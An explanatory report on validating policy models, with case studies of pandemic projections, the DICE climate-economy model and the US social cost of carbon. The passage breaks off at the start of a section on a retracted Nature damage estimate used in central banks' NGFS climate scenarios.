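# Policy models used before they were validated: climate, pandemics, credit and AI

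## What it means to validate a model used for policy

Governments, central banks and regulators use computer models to help them choose policies they cannot test first. Officials estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide with a model that links the climate to the economy. During an epidemic they use simulations of how many people will need a hospital bed, and bank supervisors rely on calculations of how many borrowers will fail to repay. All of these are decision-support tools, which are models or systems that give people information for a decision but do not make it. Ministers can ignore a model's output, but this is hard when nobody has a better estimate, and decision-makers have often acted on such output before anyone independent had compared it with outcomes. Officials who judge the risks of artificial intelligence now face the same problem, both with the figures they use to measure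 AI systems and with analyses that AI systems write.

### Verification, reproduction, fitting and validation

Suppose a health ministry buys a model that predicts how many people with flu will enter hospital each week. Programmers read the code and confirm that it matches its specification. This check, called verification, will catch a mistyped formula but not one that was already wrong in the specification.

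Next, a university team reproduces the result by running the same code on the same data and getting the same admissions figures, or nearly the same if the model uses random draws. The ministry now knows that the figures came from the model as described, but not whether they resemble actual hospital admissions.

The model's builders chose its parameters so that its curve runs close to the last ten winters of admissions. This is called fitting, and a chart of the close match is easy to mistake for a test. Validation means comparing the model's output with real outcomes that nobody used to build it, such as next winter's admissions. Validation is independent when people other than the model's builders or sellers make the comparison.

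Testing a model against future events takes time, so modelers often run a hindcast instead. They give the model only the data up to a past date, say 2015, and compare its predictions with what followed. Bankers call this a backtest. But the modelers already know what followed, and this can influence their choice of equations. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, point out that climate scientists do not always keep their hindcasts separate from the tuning of their models. A prediction published before the event is therefore better evidence.

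Repeated testing can also turn test data into fitting data. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how this happens in groundwater modeling. The modeler splits the record in two, fits the model to the first part and checks it against the second. The model usually does badly on the second part, so the modeler adjusts the parameters and tries again, and the second part becomes fitting data too. Varying the parameters and reporting a range of results does not help either. *Model confirmation in climate economics* (Millner and McDermott, 2016) observes that such exercises take the model's equations as given. They show what the equations can produce, not whether the equations describe the world.

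Official documents use these words in other ways. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to quality assurance, defines verification much as above, but uses validation to mean checking that an analysis is fit for its purpose, which an analyst could do without looking at any outcomes. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US bank regulators, validation includes both a review of the model's design and a comparison with outcomes, called "outcomes analysis". So an official who hears only that a model "has been validated" may not know whether anyone compared it with outcomes. From here on, this report uses "validation" only to mean comparison with outcomes that played no part in building the model.

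The two guides also differ on independence. The Government Analysis Function requires someone other than the analyst to assure every piece of analysis. The US regulators want reviewers to be independent enough to be objective, but consider the rigor of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organization. They also expect a bank to validate a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the bank can use the model before validation, but it should tell the people relying on the model about its limits and consider restricting its use.

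### Why a model can earn support but not proof

When Oreskes and colleagues wrote, the US government was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a permanent store for nuclear waste, and the case for the site depended partly on models of how water would move through the rock. The Department of Energy wanted to validate these models, meaning to show that they reflected "the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody could show this for a model of Yucca Mountain or any other natural system.

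Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its symbols have fixed meanings and nothing from outside can interfere. A groundwater model is open because it needs the properties of the rock everywhere, while geologists have measurements from a limited number of places and fill the gaps with assumptions.

A model's failed prediction is ambiguous, because either the central idea or one of the many assumptions around it may be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, and the author is out. A friend might conclude that the promise was false, but the author had meant it and left because of a death in the family.

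A model that predicts correctly may still be wrong. If an author plans to stay home and revise a paper when it rains, a friend who finds the author at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author may have decided that the paper was important. Logicians call the mistake of drawing that conclusion affirming the consequent. Quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel. Hausfather and colleagues found that several climate projections from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to added carbon dioxide, which makes warming come too fast. The projections also left out every other human influence on the climate, and so understated the total push toward warming. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the projected temperatures were about right.

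Oreskes and colleagues held that observations can confirm a model only to a degree. The more predictions come true, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is that the thinking behind the model is sound. Confirmation in this sense is close to what this report means by validation; Oreskes and colleagues reserved "verification" for proof of truth. They suspected that the same limits hold for many economic and artificial intelligence models.

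The argument is good, but it has limits. As the paper acknowledges, it applies to every scientific hypothesis, including the ones engineers rely on daily, so the fact that nobody can prove a model is no reason to distrust it more than another. The paper also gives little evidence of how models actually perform. It cites a review of five studies that checked groundwater models after the fact and found that none had predicted the future accurately, but five cases from one field are too few to settle much. Two years later, the ecologist Rykiel (1996) found colleagues still divided. Some called validation essential, some called it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated. Much of that disagreement is about what "validation" means.

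The 1994 paper's practical demand has lasted better. Where public safety is at stake, the modeler has to show how closely the model matches the world and where it doesn't. The paper notes that in 1986 a US federal appeals court found the government liable over a model used to set emission limits for power plants, because the government had made no effort to learn whether the model was reliable.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

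A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "Flu admissions will peak at 9,000 a week." A projection is a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held, such as "If nobody is vaccinated, flu admissions will peak at 9,000 a week." A scenario is the story that supplies those assumptions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, makes the same distinctions, and its *Glossary* describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

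Now suppose the ministry vaccinates widely and admissions peak at 5,000. The forecast was wrong, but the projection is untested because the condition it assumed never came about. That is a fair defense of the modeler, though it can also protect a bad model from criticism for decades, since assumptions about the future nearly always fail somewhere.

Sometimes an evaluator can get round this by putting in what actually happened. Hausfather and colleagues did it for 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970. Compared directly with the thermometer record, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the warming that followed. But eight had assumed a path of forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences impose on the planet, well above or below the real one. Climate modelers can't be expected to foresee how much coal people will burn. So the evaluators compared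 warming per unit of forcing instead:

implied response = F × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, a constant 3.7 watts per square meter. The result is in degrees and can be calculated for both the model and the real planet. On this measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

Correcting for forcing changed the results in both directions. James Hansen's team at NASA had published three scenarios in 1988, and the two warmer ones, which had predicted more warming than was observed, passed once the evaluators allowed for forcing. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell had matched the temperature record but now failed, because its two errors no longer cancelled. The method is limited by its assumption that warming is proportional to forcing. Hansen's coolest scenario, which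 held forcing roughly flat after 2000, failed both tests, and Hausfather and colleagues attributed its failure on the second to how far its forcing had departed from actual forcing.

This works for climate models because the physics can be separated cleanly from the guesses about emissions. It is harder elsewhere. Millner and McDermott note that when a model takes its economic growth from a fixed outside scenario, nobody can test that part in advance, because there is no equation to run from an earlier date. Another approach is to score projections only for the period when their assumptions held. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, examined projections that pooled the work of several modeling teams. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants of the virus made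 them unrealistic.

### Scoring a forecast

A careful modeler gives a range as well as a single figure. A 95% prediction interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time, and coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fell inside their intervals. About five of every 100 outcomes should fall outside. If none do, the intervals are too wide, and if 30 do, the modeler has claimed far more certainty than the model supports.

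Sound 95% intervals can miss more than five outcomes in a hundred by chance, but if the outcomes are independent, they will miss ten or more only about 3% of the time. Policy outcomes are often far from independent. One new variant can push the death counts of forty states out of their intervals in the same week, and a fall in house prices can do something similar to forecasts for thousands of loans. A hundred intervals from a single crisis may therefore provide little more evidence about a model than a handful of independent ones.

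Howerton and colleagues found that coverage in the pandemic projections was near its target while the projections' assumptions held. Millner and McDermott ran 30-year hindcasts on the growth equations of a leading climate-economy model, and in most of them actual growth fell outside the forecast range. Coverage alone is a weak standard, because a forecast that "between zero and the whole population" will be infected covers every epidemic but is useless for hospital planning.

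Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade predictions of events that either happen or don't. If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the score is (p − y)², and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

You can learn almost nothing from one such score, since an excellent forecaster who gives 70% will get a 0.49 three times in ten. The average over many forecasts is more informative. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always gives 70% averages 0.21, and one who always gives 50% averages 0.25. An overconfident forecaster who always gives 90% also averages 0.25, and one who always claims certainty that the event will happen does worse, averaging 0.30.

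A forecaster is "calibrated" if events happen as often as they predict, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Earth scientists also use "calibration" to mean fitting a model to data. Someone who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated in the first sense, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

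All this scoring assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts do affect outcomes, because people act on forecasts they consider authoritative, and that accurate economic forecasting is therefore impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it shows the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers choose that road and traffic becomes heavier.

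In policy, producing the second pattern is often the whole purpose of a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example from medicine, where doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it, and successful treatment can then worsen the model's measured performance. Suppose a sound model gives 100 patients a 70% risk, doctors treat them all, and only 20 fall ill. The model's average Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a 50% risk, and more effective treatment would make the score worse still. An epidemic simulation that precedes a lockdown, as one did in March 2020, raises the same difficulty on a national scale. Low deaths afterwards could mean that the lockdown worked or that the projection was too high. Telling the two apart requires some comparison with places that acted later or differently.

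In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, because a public prediction can still come true after people react to it. Let ŷ be the published prediction and R(ŷ) the outcome after people react. If both lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the prediction never make the outcome jump, then at least one prediction satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ). For example, if the share of drivers who take the coast road is 0.8 − 0.6ŷ, a forecast of 20% is badly wrong because 68% then take it, but a forecast of 50% is correct because 50% do.

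*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can efficiently find predictions that stay calibrated even when people's reaction to a forecast jumps. It also shows that such predictions can be perfectly calibrated and explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, publishing a forecast of 50% could leave people so unsure that the event happens half the time, which would make the forecast perfectly calibrated even though a different one would have settled the outcome.

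Self-fulfilling predictions are the more dangerous kind for anyone who relies on a model's track record. A bank that judges a borrower risky and charges more interest makes default more likely, and its data will then support its judgment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, because the data it helps to create give no reason to doubt it.

### What the choice of cases allows

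This report covers the climate, pandemic and credit models in the following sections because they influenced large decisions and are documented well enough to reconstruct how. Several are well known because they failed. These cases can't be used to calculate how often policy models fail, because models that worked seldom attract an official inquiry.

Calculating a failure rate would require a list of models chosen without regard to how they turned out. Hausfather and colleagues came close to this for climate by searching the literature for early papers that met set criteria and scoring all those they found. For government models in general, the closest starting point may be the registers of "business critical" analysis that the Government Analysis Function encourages UK departments to publish. Someone would still have to find out what happened after each listed model was used.

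## The social cost of carbon and the climate-economy models behind it

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Regulators use it to weigh the benefits of a climate rule against its costs. If a rule on car engines would prevent a million tons of emissions and the social cost of carbon is $42, the regulator counts $42 million of climate benefit. At $5 a ton, the benefit is only $5 million, which may be less than the rule costs carmakers.

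The social cost of carbon comes from integrated assessment models, which join a simple climate model to a model of the economy. US officials have relied mainly on three. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, first built DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy) around 1990. Richard Tol developed FUND, and Chris Hope developed PAGE, which Nicholas Stern used in his review of climate economics for the British government. DICE is the easiest to examine because Nordhaus has published the model and its equations.

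### How DICE works

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, set out the 2023 version. It moves forward from 2020 in five-year steps, and each step starts with the output of the whole world economy:

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and γ sets how much each contributes. A is total factor productivity, or how much a given amount of capital and labor can produce. Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. The modelers take population from United Nations projections and productivity growth from outside studies, so most of the economic growth in DICE is an input.

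Emissions depend on output:

E = (σ × Y + E_land) × (1 − μ)

Y is output before subtracting damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of that output, which at first falls by 1.5% a year. E_land is emissions from land use, and μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents, currently about 5%.

Part of each year's carbon dioxide stays in the air. Each doubling of the carbon in the atmosphere adds the same amount of forcing:

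F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅) + other forcing

M is the carbon in the atmosphere now, and M₁₇₆₅ is the amount in 1765, before industrialization. The oceans delay warming, so DICE has a fast temperature component and a slow one. At each time step, both move part of the way toward the warming that the current forcing would eventually cause. That warming is 0.324°C per watt per square meter for one component and 0.440°C for the other. Doubling carbon dioxide therefore eventually causes 3.93 × (0.324 + 0.440) = 3.0°C of warming, the central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

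The damage function turns warming into lost output:

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Barrage and Nordhaus make damage proportional to the square of warming. Their figures imply roughly Ω = 0.00344 × T², where Ω is the share of world output lost and T is warming in °C since 1765. In their model, the world economy loses 3.1% of its output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 points come from a survey of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points in the climate. Barrage and Nordhaus added the last half point to allow for harms that the studies miss. Most of the studies leave out extreme weather, the loss of species and social unrest.

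Lost output leaves less to consume and invest, which lowers output in the next step. DICE then scores each possible future by adding up the welfare of everyone in it:

W = Σ L × [c^(1−η) / (1 − η)] × Π

L is population, c is consumption per person, and η sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, an extra dollar counts a quarter as much for someone who consumes twice as much. Π is a discount factor that gives later years less weight.

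A computer searches for the emission cuts that maximize W. Under Barrage and Nordhaus's central assumptions, the best policy lets the planet warm by 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. With a discount rate of 2%, or a damage function about three times as steep, holding warming to 2°C also passes the cost-benefit test.

### From one extra ton to a price

To find the social cost of carbon, a modeler runs a climate-economy model twice, once as it stands and once with a small pulse of extra emissions in one year. In the second run, temperatures are slightly higher and people consume slightly less for a very long time. The modeler converts each year's lost consumption to its value today, adds up the results and divides the total by the number of tons in the pulse.

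A rough calculation for a single year shows the sizes involved. Suppose one ton warms the planet by half a trillionth of a degree, which is close to what climate scientists estimate. Suppose also that in 60 years the world economy produces $300 trillion a year and the planet is 3°C warmer than in 1765. Because damage rises with the square of warming, the ton's cost in that year is

2 × 0.00344 × 3 × (5 × 10⁻¹³) × $300 trillion ≈ $3.10

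The same ton does similar harm in the years before and after, so the total depends heavily on the discount rate the modeler applies to future losses. At 3% a year, that $3.10 is worth about 50 cents today, and at 5% about 16 cents.

Economists usually build the discount rate ρ from two parts:

ρ = δ + η × g

δ is a plain preference for the present over the future, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Growth belongs in the formula because a loss hurts richer people less. Millner and McDermott work through an example with δ at 1% and η at 2. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and $100 of damage in 100 years is worth 100 × e^(−3), or about $5 today. If consumption grows by 2%, the rate is 5% and the same damage is worth 100 × e^(−5), or about $0.70. One percentage point of growth makes the damage look seven times smaller.

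In DICE the effect is weaker, because damage is a share of output and a faster-growing economy has more to lose. After 100 years an economy growing by 2% is about 2.7 times as large as one growing by 1%. The $100 loss becomes about $270, worth about $1.80 today. Faster growth also raises emissions. Even so, the choice of discount rate changes the answer more than almost anything else, as Barrage and Nordhaus's results show:

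| Constant discount rate | Social cost of a ton emitted in 2020 (2019 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

Their preferred discount rate starts at 4.5% and declines over time. They begin with a 2% return on safe investments and add half of the 5% premium that investors earn for bearing risk, because they think the benefits of cutting emissions partly rise and fall with the economy. Under current policies, this rate gives a social cost of carbon of $66 a ton. Which row of the table is right depends partly on how much the welfare of future people should count, an ethical question that comparing the model with outcomes can't settle.

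### How the figure entered US rules

In 2006 the US agency that sets fuel economy standards issued new ones for light trucks and counted no benefit from lower greenhouse gas emissions, because it considered estimates of that benefit too uncertain. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008. The judges accepted that the estimates varied widely but held that the value of reducing emissions was "certainly not zero".

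*Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) describes how federal agencies then scrambled to put a value on carbon emissions. In May 2008 the fuel economy agency proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14 for worldwide damage and zero for domestic damage. By October it was recommending $2 for domestic damage and $33 for worldwide damage. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), drawing on much the same studies, used worldwide figures of $40 and $68. A National Research Council committee surveyed the literature in 2009, found values from $1 to $100, and concluded that "only order-of-magnitude estimates appear warranted".

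The White House wanted a single figure for all agencies to use, so in 2009 it convened an interagency working group. The group ran three models, DICE, FUND and PAGE, under five scenarios for growth, population and emissions. For each model and scenario, it drew 10,000 values of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases. This produced 150,000 results at each of three discount rates. The group averaged the results separately for each rate, weighting every model and scenario equally.

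In 2010 the group's central estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 was $26, in 2007 dollars and at a 3% discount rate. Its 2013 update used newer versions of the same models and raised the estimate to about $43. The 2016 report put the central estimate at $42, with $12 at a 5% discount rate and $62 at 2.5%. To represent unlikely but severe outcomes, the group also included the 95th percentile of the runs at 3%, which was $123.

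The group took the three modelers' equations as given in all 150,000 runs. FUND consistently produced lower damage estimates than the other two models, and the group averaged all three without saying which it considered most accurate. The $123 figure therefore reflects the spread of the models' results and could be far from the real upper end of the damage.

In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the federal interagency working group had developed its estimates of the social cost of carbon. It reported that the group made decisions by consensus, used existing models and disclosed limitations. It did not assess the quality of the estimates.

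EPA used the social cost of carbon to value the benefits of the Clean Power Plan, its 2014 proposal to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. The same year, a federal judge in Colorado overturned a coal lease because the Bureau of Land Management had left out the cost of greenhouse gases. The bureau had argued that no standard method existed, but the judge pointed to the working group's method. After that ruling, an agency that left climate damage out of its analysis risked losing in court, even if it distrusted the models.

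President Trump disbanded the working group in 2017, and EPA produced new estimates from similar models with different inputs. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains that the agency counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. In a 2019 rule on power plants, the social cost of carbon ranged from $1 to $8. Most of the fall came from these two choices, which required no new evidence about the climate.

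### Tests of the growth and climate equations

Nobody can check the social cost of carbon against an outcome, because nobody can observe the same world without the extra ton of emissions. Evaluators can test only the individual parts of a model.

Millner and McDermott tested the part of DICE that projects economic growth. In the version they tested, productivity growth starts at some rate and slowly declines toward a lower one. They took US data from 1870 to 2010, fitted the starting rate and the speed of decline to one stretch of it, and used the fitted model to predict what came next. They made the test easier for the model, including by supplying the true size of the future labor force.

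The model's forecast from 1920 fell far below actual output in the later twentieth century. The model had fitted the previous 50 years well, and Millner and McDermott think economists of the time would have found its forecast plausible. But there was no sign in those years of the productivity boom that followed the Second World War. The model also underestimated investment, which made the error grow over time.

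They then repeated the test for every starting year from 1900 to 1980, fitting the model to 30 years of data and predicting the next 30. Actual growth fell outside the forecast range in most of these tests. With 50-year windows starting from 1920 to 1960, the model did badly before the war and well after it. Someone who tested it only on the most recent 60 years would have trusted it too much.

A 30-year test can be useful even though climate change is slow, because under common settings of DICE, half of the social cost of carbon comes from what happens in the first 30 years.

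The hindcast has several weaknesses. Forecasts made a year apart share 29 of their 30 years, so the 81 overlapping tests contain fewer than four separate 30-year periods, and those include the Depression and a world war. The forecast ranges reflect only uncertainty about the fitted parameters and make no allowance for shocks, so even a good growth model would miss more often than its ranges suggested. The test also covers only the United States, while DICE projects growth for the whole world. It is good evidence that such forecasts are overconfident, but weaker evidence that DICE's current growth path is too high or too low.

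Barrage and Nordhaus have since taken their productivity growth from newer studies, which this hindcast did not cover. A more elaborate theory of growth may not help, since Millner and McDermott tried two and found neither gave usable forecasts. They could not run the test on FUND or PAGE because both models take growth from outside scenarios.

In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, Nordhaus (2018) compared the first published version of his DICE model, from 1992, with the version in use 25 years later. He measured the change in each projection in standard deviations of its estimated forecast error. The projections for 2100 had risen by 1.03 standard deviations for world output, 1.02 for climate damage and 1.22 for temperature.

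Projected emissions had hardly changed, with a ratio of −0.15, but this was partly luck. Nordhaus had raised his projection of output and lowered that of emissions per dollar of output, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. He concluded that the economic projections were the least precise part of the model. Some had changed massively even for years that had already arrived by 2017.

The social cost of carbon was among the figures that rose most sharply, and it has kept rising. The 2016 version of DICE gave $31 for a ton emitted in 2015, in 2010 dollars, and the 2023 version gives $66 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2019 dollars. Inflation and the later emission date explain some of that increase, but Barrage and Nordhaus also nearly doubled the damage coefficient.

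Modelers rarely publish audits like this, and this one is useful. But it mostly compares one version of a model with another, and a revision can make a projection less accurate. Nordhaus also used the 2008 and 2016 versions to estimate the forecast errors, so we can't tell from the audit whether he was overconfident in 1992.

*The Climate in Climate Economics* (Folini, Friedl and colleagues, 2024) compared the climate half of DICE's 2016 version with the large models that climate scientists use. It found that the equations had a suitable form but the wrong parameters, both for how long carbon stays in the air and for how temperature responds. The official US figures came from earlier versions, so this result does not show how wrong those figures were.

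Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the carbon equations in 2023. Under the old equations, the same share of each ton stayed in the air regardless of how much people had already emitted. In reality, oceans and forests absorb a smaller share as total emissions grow. In full carbon-cycle models, about 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon remains in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tons. The new equations closely match historical concentrations but are still inaccurate for the largest pulse.

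Economists could find and fix this fault because climate scientists had better models, which they had already tested against observations. Economists have no such benchmark for the damage function.

### The argument over the damage function

In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck calls these models "close to useless" for analyzing policy and describes the DICE damage function as "made up out of thin air". The function assumes that damage rises with the square of warming, but there is no theoretical reason to choose the square over the cube.

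The choice of damage curve matters little at the temperatures people have lived through, but a great deal at the higher ones they worry about. If one curve rises with the square of warming, another rises with the cube, and both give a 3.1% loss at 3°C, then at 1.5°C they give losses of 0.8% and 0.4%. Economists could hardly detect that gap among the effects of recessions, wars and changes in technology. The losses are 7.0% and 10.5% at 4.5°C, and 12% and 25% at 6°C. Millner and McDermott agree that the warming so far has been too small to test any particular curve.

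Pindyck also rejects the usual remedy of giving the uncertain parameters probability distributions and running the model thousands of times, as the working group had done with climate sensitivity. He argues that if nobody knows the right equation, nobody knows the right distributions for its parameters either. In earlier work, he found that three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid it. He thinks that putting such guesses into a computer model makes them seem more scientific than they are.

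He does not oppose climate policy. He believes the best reason for strict limits on emissions is the chance of a catastrophe, and that we can learn nothing from the models about how likely one is. He would rather ask experts directly, an idea discussed in a later section.

Metcalf and Stock defend the models mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. (Stock had been a member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which helped convene the working group.) They argue that agencies need some figure to do a cost-benefit analysis, and that leaving climate damage out amounts to setting it at zero, the one value everyone can agree is wrong. They would treat the official estimate as provisional and have the government keep updating it in public as research improves.

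Metcalf and Stock also expected the research to improve quickly. Economists had begun to measure how changes in the weather affect economic growth, health and crime. Others were building estimates from the ground up. One team combined insurers' data on coastal buildings with elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate what higher seas would cost on the US East Coast. Metcalf and Stock conceded that economists can learn little from short-run weather about how people adapt to a lasting change, or whether a hot year slows growth permanently. Pindyck knew of the weather studies and thought they could not show what decades at 5°C of warming would do.

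Pindyck overstates his case when he says there are no data. The DICE damage curve summarizes published studies, which provide some evidence about modest warming. He is right about severe warming, and Barrage and Nordhaus largely agree. They warn that their function is not well suited to warming above 4°C, and about a sixth of their estimated damage at 3°C is an allowance based on their own judgment.

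Metcalf and Stock hoped that research would narrow the range, but so far it has not. In 2024 Barrage and Nordhaus reported that methods of estimating damage still gave diverging results. When they used a curve from another survey of the literature, with a 9% loss at 3°C instead of 3.1%, the social cost of carbon came to $124. *Nature* published one prominent estimate that its authors later retracted, as the next section describes. The argument that zero is wrong still holds, and it is a good reason to use some positive figure, but it doesn't help a regulator choose between $40 and $400.

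### What EPA repaired in 2023

The working group had asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to improve its estimates. In a 2017 report, the Academies recommended a new framework with separate modules for population and economic growth, climate, damage and discounting, so that specialists could check and update each one. They also found that the government's 2003 discounting guidance did not deal properly with very long periods or with uncertainty about future rates.

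President Biden brought the working group back in 2021, and it reissued its old estimates, adjusted for inflation. EPA meanwhile built new estimates along the lines the Academies had recommended and published them in 2023. The agency replaced the single growth paths with probabilistic projections of population and income. It modeled the climate with FaIR, a small model developed by climate scientists that is also the source of the new carbon equations in DICE. It drew its damage estimates from three sources, one of which added up local effects around the world, and it linked the discount rate to economic growth.

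The central estimate was $190 (in 2020 dollars) for a ton emitted in 2020, using a discount rate of 2%. For a ton emitted in 2030, estimates ranged from $140 at a 2.5% rate to $380 at 1.5%.

EPA's changes fixed real flaws in the earlier models. The climate module now behaved like the larger climate models, and the discount rate was higher in futures where people grew richer. The three damage estimates drew on more recent research than the damage curves in DICE, FUND and PAGE. But EPA had no more evidence than anyone else about the effects of 4°C of warming.

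A good part of the increase from $42 to $190 also came from discounting. In DICE, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% is enough to double the social cost of carbon. At 2%, DICE gives $176, close to EPA's figure, and Barrage and Nordhaus found that several recent models agree fairly well once they use the same discount rate. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the modelers read the same studies and could share the same mistakes.

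### Out of federal use in 2025 and 2026

President Trump disbanded the working group again by executive order on January 20, 2025, and withdrew its estimates. In May the acting head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations told agencies how to carry out the order. Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, said that the cases in which agencies would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases would be "few to none". Under the guidance, an agency should not convert its emissions into dollars even if a court required it to count them in tons.

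Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great. Growth, technology and the discount rate, which are on his list, are weak points that Pindyck had identified, as had Millner and McDermott. But he also listed whether greenhouse gas emissions are changing the climate at all, which is much less uncertain. Climate models have been tested on that point, and most of the projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined did well.

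The memo brings back the position that the appeals court rejected in 2008. An analysis that puts a dollar value on a rule's costs but not on its climate benefits treats those benefits as zero, even if everyone agrees they are uncertain. Clark argued that no Supreme Court decision requires agencies to put a price on emissions. If an appeals court ruled that a statute did require it, the agency was to consult the Justice Department about options for not following the ruling elsewhere.

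In February 2026 EPA went further and repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the emission standards for cars and trucks that depended on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA estimated in 2024 that the standards would bring net economic benefits, but in 2026 it estimated that repealing them would bring net benefits in three of the four scenarios it modeled. The two analyses are hard to compare because EPA changed its methods, and the second left out the health effects of other air pollutants. The repeal analysis also ignored the effect on the climate, according to E&E News' *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding*. During the first Trump administration, EPA had valued climate damage at a few dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

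In September 2026 EPA (2026) announced the repeal of most of its 2024 greenhouse gas requirements for power plants, which it said would save more than $300 billion, and proposed to rescind the rest. Some states still use the social cost of carbon in their own decisions. In October the governor of Virginia published an energy plan that refers to it, which led a public radio reporter to explain the term to listeners in Pope (2026), *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

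## The retracted damage estimate in central banks' climate scenarios

The US government has dropped the social cost of carbon, but many central banks still use climate-economy models to judge whether banks and insurers could cope with climate change. Much of this work relies on ready-made scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and financial supervisors. Eight institutions founded it in December 2017, and it had 152 members by January 2026, according to its *From Principles to Practice* (2026).

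In November 2024 the network adopted a new damage function for its scenarios from a paper that *Nature* had published seven months earlier. Projected losses from gradual climate change grew by a factor of two to four. In summer 2025 other researchers showed that the paper's result depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan, and its authors retracted it that December.

### What the scenarios are for

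In a climate stress test, a supervisor describes a possible future and asks banks how much money they would lose in it. The fifth version of the NGFS scenarios contains seven such futures. Under "Current Policies", governments keep their existing measures and add no new ones. Under "Delayed Transition", they wait until 2030 and then cut emissions quickly. A bank can lose money because a coal company it lent to goes out of business, which supervisors call transition risk, or because the changing climate itself harms borrowers, which they call physical risk.

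*Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network produces its figures. Three integrated assessment models calculate energy use, carbon prices and emissions for each scenario. A simple climate model then estimates temperatures, a damage function uses the temperatures to estimate lost output, and NiGEM, a model of the world economy, estimates the wider effects.

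The NGFS measures losses against a hypothetical economy without climate change. In its background projections, world output grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. A 15% loss would reduce the 2050 figure to about $239 trillion, still more than twice the 2015 output.

The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and authorities in Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan have used the scenarios, according to *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. A researcher at IIASA, an Austrian institute that helps build the scenarios, says central banks "obligate" commercial banks to use them in stress tests.

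### How Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated the damage

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature* on April 17, 2024. They used about 40 years of weather and income data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in the weather had affected each region's economic growth (Scimex, *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*). They then applied those effects to expected future changes in climate.

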